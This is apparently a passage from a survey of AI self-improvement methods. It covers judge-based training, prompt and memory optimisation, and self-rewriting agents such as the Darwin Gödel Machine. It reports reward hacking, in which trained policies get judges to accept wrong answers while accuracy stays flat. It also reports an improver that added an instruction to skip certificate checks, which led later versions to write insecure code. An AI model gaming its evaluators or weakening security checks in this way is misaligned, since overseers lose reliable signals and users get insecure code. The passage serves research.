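Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this problem at OpenAI in 2022. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Then they optimised answers against a small model and tracked the score from the large one. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the large model's score followed these curves:

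$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast it erodes. For picking the best of $n$ answers, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true quality peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, returns to its starting level when $d = 5$ and then keeps falling, while the small model's score continues to rise. The two models rank answers mostly the same way at first, but further optimisation increasingly selects answers that the small model scores too highly.

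In Zhou's experiment, accuracy did not rise. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, using the format that suppressed its reasoning. It then judged the answers without access to the correct ones and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using a program to compare its final answers with the known ones. Neither the judging nor the training used the results of this comparison. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

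A judge that accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, from a model with accuracy $a$, has a pass rate of

$$p = at + (1-a)f$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.96 and $f$ was 0.65, which gives 0.72. Training barely affected $a$ or $t$ but raised $f$ to about 0.91. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic and no impressive-sounding padding.

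The formula also limits how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy to $1-a$, or about 0.8 here. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 0.09. The large gap therefore depended on preventing the model from reasoning. But a model is also often wrong on problems it hasn't yet learned to solve, and those are the problems where we would most want its feedback to teach it something. Even then, the failure doesn't always occur, and it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

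As a control, Zhou replaced the judge with a check against the known answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, so optimising for the judge's approval caused the inflation. But even checking against the known answers raised accuracy by only 0.03 in such a short training run, so the flat accuracy under the judge is weak evidence that its feedback could never teach anything.

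Wang compared judges of different sizes. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion weights, which was smaller than any of its judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, at the start and late in training | Policy's accuracy, at the start and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
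| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges did less damage, but none of Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge improved average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy still showed no clear gain. Wang also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and that penalty might have limited the damage.

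### Why more judges didn't solve it

If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, several judges would rarely accept the same wrong answer. Zhou tested this by giving the trained model's answers to judges that came from other model families and had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
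| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

According to Zhou, this happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers overall. Independent judges with that rate would all accept the same wrong answer 22% of the time ($0.6^3$), but these three all accept it 38% of the time because they all tend to accept the plausible ones. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three judges accept the same wrong answer 73% of the time.

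The measured overlap was smaller than in this example. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge accepting many wrong answers on its own. Requiring agreement can't help much when training against one judge also leads the others to accept more wrong answers.

Using all three judges as the reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy the criteria they had in common. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

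Changing the judging procedure worked much better. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the problem before judging, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's accuracy on those problems}$$

which was about 0.07 here.

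This remedy requires the judge to solve each problem first, so it loses the benefit of checking being easier than answering. The judge can then correct a policy only on problems that it can solve itself, which is the limit the sceptic raised. In Zhou's coding tests, answering first made a weak judge less reliable because its own programs were usually wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet work for essays.

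### Whether gains follow the reliability of the signal

Chen, Wang and Qu rank feedback by how far it can be trusted. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by execution (tests and compilers), learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They claim that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

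Some evidence supports them. They cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of change between versions fell by 55%, but one verification step in the third round increased it again. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better programs and have made some of the field's clearest discoveries, both use automatic evaluators near the top of the ranking.

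Other results don't follow this ranking. R-Zero learned from agreement among its own answers, the least reliable kind of signal, but before it declined, its gains in mathematics were nearly as large as those from training on human-labelled problems. Signals near the top of the ranking can also fail. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a model trained on whether its code passed tests. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. In a robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests although the robot never completed the task.

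Signals of the same kind also vary widely in reliability. Late in training, Wang's judges accepted from 47% to 99% of wrong answers. Zhou cut one judge's errors from 72% to 1.2% by changing only the procedure. The ranking seems better at predicting how long a loop can run before it goes wrong than how much it gains at first.

Comparing famous systems can't isolate the effect of the feedback signal, because proof checkers and human-like judges work on different tasks. A fair test would change only the signal and keep the model, tasks and computation the same. Zhou's and Wang's controls do this to compare model judges with known answers. Training on known answers added about five points of accuracy at most. Weak judges made a larger difference by doing damage. Wang's smaller policy began at about 32% and ended at 32% with known answers, 33% with the best judge and 2% with the worst.

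## Prompts and memory revised by AI

In most of the methods described so far, a training program uses feedback to adjust the weights. Other methods use feedback to change the text a model reads, such as its instructions or its notes from earlier tasks. These methods leave the weights fixed, as *Self-Harness* did.

### Searching for better instructions

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method, searches for effective instructions. A model sees several inputs with their correct outputs and writes many instructions that could have produced those outputs. A program scores each instruction on examples and keeps the best ones. The model can then write variations on them.

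OPRO, from 2023, also shows the model its earlier instructions and their scores, then asks for a better one. For one of Google's PaLM 2 models, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", a popular instruction written by people.

Many systems call a model several times with different prompts, for example once to write a search query and once to answer from the results. DSPy is a programming framework for such systems, and its optimisers choose all the prompts. A simple optimiser runs the system on training examples and copies successful attempts into the prompts as demonstrations. A later one, MIPROv2, chooses instructions and demonstrations together. As configured in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt.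 A system with two prompts therefore has $(18 \times 18)^2 = 104{,}976$ combinations, far too many to test, so MIPROv2 tests some of them, estimates which choices go with high scores, and uses the estimate to pick what to test next.

TextGrad passes written criticism back through the system instead of relying on scores alone. If the final answer lacks a date, a model comments first on the answer, then on the search query that failed to find the date, and then on the prompt that produced that query. The name alludes to backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, but TextGrad's "gradients" are written comments, not derivatives.

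### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written feedback with a search that keeps several prompts in play. It starts with simple prompts and two sets of examples, one to learn from and one for selection. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a candidate (a full set of prompts for the system) and one prompt in it to revise. It runs the system on three examples from the first set.
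2. A model reads the prompt, the records of the three attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It then writes a new prompt that addresses what went wrong.
3. The system tries the same three examples again with the new prompt. If the score hasn't improved, the program discards the revision.
4. Otherwise the new candidate joins the pool, and the program scores it on the whole selection set.

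When the budget of rollouts runs out, the candidate with the highest average on the selection set wins.

Three examples are a weak test of a revision. If the revision has no effect and the system solves half of such tasks, the run after the revision still scores higher than the run before it 34% of the time. The selection set gives a better estimate, but scoring candidates on it uses most of the rollouts.

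"Pareto" describes how the program picks the next candidate to revise. Suppose candidate A solves selection questions 1, 2 and 3, B solves only question 4, and C solves questions 1 and 2. The program drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A is the best on three questions and B on one, so the program picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If it always revised the candidate with the best average, it would never return to B and might lose whatever solved question 4. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate.

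One of Agrawal and colleagues' examples comes from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system searches once, summarises what it found, and writes a second query. This is the prompt for the second query before and after GEPA revised it:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." |
| After (condensed) | Write a query for documents that the first search missed and the answer still needs. Look in the summary for a broader or related topic to search for. Don't rephrase the question or repeat known facts. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the whole region, search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. |

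The revised prompt explains a task that the original did not describe. Revising this prompt and the system's others raised the system's HotpotQA score with GPT-4.1 Mini from 38% to 69%. The Madeira example presumably comes from a training question. The revising model has standing instructions from GEPA to include such facts, which can help on similar tasks but also make the prompt more specific to the training examples.

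### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the same systems with GRPO, using Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task. Scores are in percent.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
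| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts because nobody could know in advance that it wouldn't find a better prompt.

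Part of GEPA's lead over GRPO probably comes from more informative feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's written feedback lists the documents that the search failed to find, while GRPO gets only a number. GEPA led by the most on these two tasks. It led by less than a point on one mathematics task and lost on the other.

The GRPO runs were also short. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 220 times as many rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison, although training all the weights left a similar gap on a simpler version of HoVer. Their results are good evidence that a system can learn faster from revised prompts when it has only a few thousand attempts, but they don't show which method would do better with many more.

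### When a revised prompt doesn't generalise

A prompt can do well on the examples used to select it and badly on others. IFBench is a good test of this because its test constraints don't appear in the training data. The original one-line prompt scored 36.9% on IFBench. The prompt from the version of the search that always revises the best candidate scored 30.4%, and the prompt from GEPA+Merge, a variant that combines prompts from different branches of the search, scored 28.2%, although both had done better than the original on the selection examples. MIPROv2 also lowered the AIME 2025 score from 27.3% to 20.0%, but that is a difference of only 11 answers out of 150, on 30 problems attempted five times each.

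A prompt written for one model can also improve another. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In mathematics, however, most of the gain was lost. The transferred prompts added 1.1 points on LiveBench-Math, compared with 5.9 for GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts, and 3.3 points on AIME, compared with 10. This may be because advice on solving problems depends more on a particular model's mistakes than advice on what to search for, which may suit any model.

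### Notes from earlier attempts

Prompt optimisation usually ends before anyone uses the system, but an agent can keep adding to its memory as it works. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a model that fails a task reads the record of its attempt, writes a short note on what went wrong, and tries again with the note in its prompt. The Reflexion paper reports a score of 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without such notes. Each note concerns one task, so the method mainly helps with retries.

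ExpeL draws lessons that apply across tasks. It first collects successful and failed attempts at a set of training tasks. A model then compares a failure with a success on the same task, or looks for what successes on different tasks have in common, and edits a shared list of lessons. The model can add a lesson, reword one, or vote one up or down. A lesson that loses enough votes is removed. On a new task, the agent reads the list along with some successful attempts at similar tasks.

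ExpeL requires each attempt to be labeled a success or a failure. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judge assigns this label after each task, so the agent can keep learning without known answers. A model then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and stores each as an entry with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. For the next task, a program retrieves the entries closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the agent's instructions.

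They compared it with two other kinds of memory on WebArena's website tasks. The agent attempted each task before learning from it, so lessons from a task could not inflate the score on that task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No memory | Records of past attempts (Synapse) | Routines from successes (AWM) | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
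| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

The agents also needed fewer steps per task, for example 8.3 instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts to draw lessons added another 2.4 to 3 points, but took far more computation.

If the judge mistakenly approves a failed attempt, the model extracts strategies from it, which can add bad entries to memory. The gains in the table suggest that useful entries outweighed bad ones on WebArena, but a weaker judge or harder tasks could reverse that.

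### Losing detail when a model rewrites its memory

ReasoningBank only adds entries, so its memory keeps growing. A method called Dynamic Cheatsheet instead has a model rewrite the whole memory after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can fail suddenly. In a run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks with everyday apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60 and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory. The paper calls this context collapse. Smaller losses can also add up over many rewrites.

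Agentic context engineering, or ACE, avoids full rewrites by storing the memory as a list of numbered items. The agent attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it. A second call to the same model draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into a few new or revised items. An ordinary program merges these into the list without rewriting the other items. It also counts how often each item helped or did harm, and removes near-duplicates.

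The table gives average scores in percent with DeepSeek-V3.1. "Before use" means the system learned from training tasks first, and "during use" means it learned from the test tasks while working through them.

| Method | When it learns | Known answers available | AppWorld | Two finance benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | Before use | Yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
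| ACE | Before use | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | Before use | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During use | No | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE | During use | No | 56.1 | 72.9 |

(The paper's main comparison gives ACE 59.5 on AppWorld during use, but that version had also learned from training tasks beforehand. The 56.1 is a fairer match for Dynamic Cheatsheet.)

ACE learned almost as well without known answers as with them on AppWorld, where running code shows whether an action worked. The finance results depended more on known answers. On FiNER, which asks for the right label for each figure in a financial document, learning during use without known answers lowered ACE's score from 70.7% to 67.3%. A wrong label causes no error message, so the model had little to learn from except its own judgments of its answers.

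Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed instructions and can work out for themselves which parts matter. But Agrawal and colleagues present short prompts as an advantage of GEPA, and *GenericAgent* (2026) notes that models struggle to find information in the middle of a long text and that irrelevant material competes for their attention. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, to find instructions that lower scores, a prompt with a few irrelevant facts added about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%.

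The right length for a prompt or memory probably depends on the task. An AppWorld agent needs many details about how each app works, and a summary loses them. Zhang and colleagues say that HotpotQA often benefits more from brief advice on how to search, and that a number puzzle such as Game of 24 may need only one rule.

### Changing how memory works

Adding an entry differs from changing how a memory stores and retrieves entries. Let $m_t$ be the stored memory, $\tau_t$ the record of the latest task and $q$ the next request. A write procedure $W$ updates the memory, and a read procedure $R$ selects what the model sees:

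$$m_{t+1} = W(m_t, \tau_t) \qquad\qquad \text{text added to the prompt} = R(m_{t+1}, q)$$

In ReasoningBank and ACE, the entries change, but people have fixed $W$ and $R$. Suppose an agent has 500 notes and retrieves the five closest in meaning to the request. When asked to book a flight to Oslo, it may retrieve five notes about Oslo and miss the one about the airline's date format. Writing another note may not help, but a new read procedure that looks up notes by website would fix the problem and make many old notes useful again.

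Some methods revise more than individual memory entries but don't redesign the whole memory. Zhou and colleagues describe A-MEM, which revises the links between related notes, and ACON, which revises the guidelines for compressing an agent's history. ACON finds tasks that the agent completes with its full history but fails with the compressed one, then changes the guidelines so that the compressed history keeps the missing information.

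*MemEvolve* (2025) has an AI redesign the memory system itself. It divides existing memory systems into parts that encode, store, retrieve and manage information, so that a search can change or recombine them. Agents then work through tasks with each new design, and their results guide the next round. The resulting designs gave the agent more control over its own memory and organised entries in a hierarchy with several levels of abstraction.

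Testing a memory design takes longer than testing a single entry, because the agent has to fill the memory before anyone can see how well the design works. Gains are also hard to attribute. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, describes MemEvolve as revising both the stored memories and their structure, so comparing MemEvolve with an agent that has no memory would mix the two effects. A better test would give the old and new designs the same records to store and then compare them on the same new tasks.

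### Wrong lessons that persist

A bad note in an agent's memory can do more damage than a bad answer because it can affect every task that retrieves it. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) measured how memory of a failure affects later work, using 100 pairs of related insurance and consulting tasks from the ThinkingBox benchmark. The agent failed the first task in each pair, then repaired its work with feedback. It succeeded on the second task 42% of the time without any memory, 23% with the full record of the failed attempt, and 67% with the record of both the failure and the repair.

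The rise from 23% to 67% overstates the value of the repaired memory, because part of it comes from removing the harm the bad memory caused. The repair turned 46 failures on the second task into successes, but the agent had already solved 22 of those with no memory. Compared with having no memory, the repaired memory raised the success rate by 25 percentage points.

Much of the transfer was procedural. The tasks required the agent to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards. The agent broke this rule in 55 tasks when given the record of the failure, and in two when given the repaired record.

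Repairing the memory brought no clear gain on another benchmark, APEX, which has tasks in banking, law and consulting. In one pair of tasks, the user approved full-year discounting in the first and asked for mid-year discounting in the second. In the second task, the agent calculated both figures, then used the full-year one because its memory listed that method as user-approved. This lesson was right for the first task, but the memory included no limits on when to apply it. The agent failed the second task with every version of the repaired memory, although it solved the task without memory.

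Later rounds of improvement don't necessarily remove a bad lesson. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents in which researchers planted misleading tasks in the system's benchmark. The tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, and the improver added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The clean benchmark probably gave the improver no reason to remove the instruction, because code that skips a security check still passes tests that don't cover security.

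Text is easier to correct than weights. Once someone finds a bad instruction or note, they can delete it, though other notes the system derived from it may remain.

### When to train the weights instead

Revising text works best when a person could write down what the model lacks, such as an app's rules or the order of steps in a procedure. It also suits developers who can't run many rollouts or who use a commercial model whose weights they can't change. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six tasks.

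Training works better than revising prompts for skills that take practice. On AIME 2025, training with GRPO gained 10.7 points and revising prompts with GEPA gained 4.7. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much longer training gained 62 points on AIME 2024. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Instructions probably help less here because telling a model to check its algebra doesn't make it good at algebra.

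Heavy use also favours training, because the model has to process its instructions and memory on every request. Over a million requests, a memory of 18,000 tokens adds 18 billion tokens of input. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, and Zhang and colleagues found that this discount cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6% with GPT-5.1. With that saving, the memory would still cost about as much as 3 billion tokens at full price. A model that had learned the same material through training wouldn't have to process it on each request.

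## Workflows, tools and agent code written by AI

Instructions and notes can only change what a model reads. The code around the model controls how many times it is called during a task, what each call receives, which tools it can use and when the work stops. An AI can write that code too, again without changing the model's weights.

### Searching for workflows

A workflow is the series of model calls and checks that turns a task into an answer. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), from 2024, has a model invent workflows and write each one as a Python function. The search starts from an archive of workflows designed by people, such as step-by-step reasoning and Self-Refine, with their scores. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new workflow, writes the code and reviews it twice. A program then tests the new workflow on validation questions and adds it to the archive with its score,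 so later rounds can build on it.

After 30 rounds of search, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions, the best agent scored 79.4 on DROP, a reading test, compared with 65.8 for the best human design. On MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. A search cost about $300 on tests like these and $500 on ARC puzzles.

AFlow, also from 2024, makes smaller changes. It assembles workflows from code and ready-made steps, such as voting among several answers or running tests on a program. The search forms a tree in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is one modification. The program picks workflow $i$ out of $n$ candidates with probability

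$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\frac{e^{\alpha s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, three workflows that score 70, 68 and 60 have probabilities of 61%, 31% and 8%, so weak designs still get an occasional chance. A model then modifies the chosen workflow, after reading which earlier modifications to it helped or hurt. AFlow tests each new workflow five times on the validation questions, for up to 20 rounds, so a full search can take 100 passes through them.

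The AFlow paper reports an average score on six benchmarks 5.7% higher than that of human designs and 19.5% higher than that of ADAS. These figures imply that ADAS scored about 11% below the human designs, although it had beaten human designs in its own tests. The two sets of tests used different models and benchmarks, and AFlow's developers ran ADAS themselves, so it's hard to say which comparison is fairer. On some tasks, a small model with an AFlow workflow beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of GPT-4o's running cost. If a workflow saves one cent per request, a $300 search pays for itself after 30,000 requests.

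### Tools and skills

A model can also write programs for its own later use. In Voyager, from 2023, GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing code. It proposes a task suited to its current situation, writes a program for it, runs the program in the game and repairs it using the error messages. A second GPT-4 call judges whether the task is done. If so, the system stores the program in a skill library with a description. For each new task, it retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match it. Programs can call earlier ones, so a skill for making an iron pickaxe can use a stored skill for mining iron.

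Voyager collected 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents. When its developers removed the judge, the number fell by 73%, probably because the agent could no longer tell when to repair a program and when to move on. The library grows, but the way Voyager proposes tasks and writes programs stays the same. For this reason, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes Voyager from systems that rewrite their own improvement process.

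One model can write tools for another to use. In a 2023 method called LLMs as Tool Makers, GPT-4 writes and tests a Python function for a type of problem, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 then uses it on every later problem of that type. Agents can also write tools in the middle of a job. Ren and colleagues describe a software agent, Live-SWE-agent, that does this. A tool written this way is a persistent change only if it is available for later tasks.

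### Revising a skill over many rounds

Many current agents store skills as instructions for a type of task, sometimes with code attached. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had three models revise such skills for up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks, and the same model read the records of those attempts and proposed up to four edits. The revised skill replaced the old one unless its validation score was lower. The researchers then chose the skill with the best validation score and tested it on other tasks.

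These are the results for GPT-5.5, in percent:

| Benchmark | Validation, before and after | Test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.0 → 82.1 | 50.2 → 85.8 |
| OfficeQA (questions about financial documents) | 77.6 → 87.8 | 62.8 → 69.6 |
| SearchQA (questions with web snippets) | 80.0 → 82.0 | 75.6 → 77.9 |
| LiveMath | 51.4 → 57.1 | 49.1 → 42.5 |
| DocVQA (questions about page images) | 96.2, original kept | 92.0, original kept |

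The LiveMath scores are consistent with a validation set of 35 questions, which would mean the revised skill got two more questions right in validation but seven fewer of the 106 on the test. Across all models and benchmarks, the researchers selected a revised skill in 11 of 14 cases, and nine of those did better on the test.

Only 55 of 388 revisions set a new validation record: 38 of the 167 in the first four rounds (23%) and 17 of the 221 after that (8%). *Skill-R1* (2026) also found that the largest gains came early. But six of Liu and colleagues' 11 selected skills first appeared between rounds six and nine, so stopping after four rounds would have missed them.

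The researchers also varied which records the model saw. In all 11 cases, the selected skill came from a run that included failures. A model that sees only successes may mistake something they happen to share for a rule. After reading eight successful attempts at LiveMath, DeepSeek V4-Pro changed its skill to require the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter, and validation accuracy fell from 40.0% to 11.4%.

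Revising a skill can improve results more than allowing extra attempts. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 with the original skill solved 54.8% of tasks when success in any of several attempts counted. With the revised skill, it solved 85.8% in a single attempt. The agent had been leaving formulas in cells that the checker read as empty, and the revised skill told it to write the values, reopen the file and check them. On SearchQA, where the new skill mainly improved the form of the answers, repeated attempts worked nearly as well.

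Revising an agent's skills without feedback can make the agent worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), 30 rounds of such revision lowered the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna solved at least once in 16 attempts from 75.3% to 63.2%. Because each task got 16 attempts, random variation between attempts can't explain the loss. The revised skills had probably lost information, as memories do when a model keeps rewriting them.

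### A program that improves itself

In all these methods, people wrote the procedure that proposes changes. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, applies that procedure to itself. It begins with a short program, the improver $I$, which takes another program $s$ and a scoring function $u$, asks a language model for several better versions of $s$, and returns the one that scores highest. To score the improver itself, STOP runs it on a set $D$ of practice problems and averages the scores of the programs it returns:

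$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s)\big), \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t(\hat u, I_t)$$

In the second equation, the improver receives its own code as input, with $\hat u$ as the scoring function. With GPT-4, the improver rewrote itself to use well-known search methods, such as keeping several promising versions at once or combining parts of good ones. The new improvers found better programs. This is an improver gain because the score measures the programs the improver produces for others.

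The gain depends on the underlying model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An improver only organizes the model's proposals, so it can help only if some of them are good. The chance that 20 proposals include at least one real improvement is 88% if one in ten is an improvement, but 2% if one in a thousand is. A weak model may also break the improver while trying to rewrite it.

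### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003 and described in *Goedel Machines*, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof and keeps an archive of variants, as in biological evolution.

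They started with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each of 80 rounds produced a new agent in the following way:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scores and few children.
2. OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
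4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it passes the first stage. On SWE-bench, the most promising children face 200 in total.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A separate model therefore decides what to change, and the agent carries it out. (That model also sees the tests for the failed task. The researchers inspected the resulting code and found no hard-coded solutions.)

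For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four children, one that scores 40% and has none, and one that scores 20% and has one. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.024, so the program picks them 25%, 68% and 6% of the time. It picks the agent that scores 40% most often because that agent has no children yet.

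The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The final agent could view selected lines, replace individual pieces of text, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Some of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would not have found it. Part of the gain came from using more computation per task, because the agent could try each task several times.

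On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225. If the final agent again solved 38% of those 50 tasks, it solved about 29% of the other 175. That is double the starting agent's rate, but a gain of 14 points instead of 24. The SWE-bench score can't be corrected in this way, because its tasks also helped select the winning agent.

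Transfer to other benchmarks and models gives better evidence that the agent improved in general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, though, the agent evolved with o3-mini gained only 1.2 points on one Claude model and 1.3 on the other. Each gain is about three tasks and could easily be chance.

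The controls each removed or changed one part of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the search still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full method gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so about three-fifths of the improvement didn't need a better editor. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the evidence that agents became better at improving agents. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point difference there is probably not due to chance.

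The full method's advantage could partly reflect higher spending, however. Its SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or no archive each cost about $10,000. All three ran for 80 rounds, but 51% of the full method's child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% in each of the other two versions. More working agents meant more full tests, and so more chances to find a good one. A comparison with equal spending would show how much of the advantage remains.

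### Judging a parent by its descendants

The rule for choosing parents uses the number of children an agent has, but not how well they did. It also treats a high-scoring agent as a good starting point, which it may not be. An agent tuned to one kind of task can score well but have code so tangled that later edits break it. Another agent may have a precise editing tool that doesn't help it at first but benefits all its descendants. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also warn that an agent's score can diverge from its descendants' scores.

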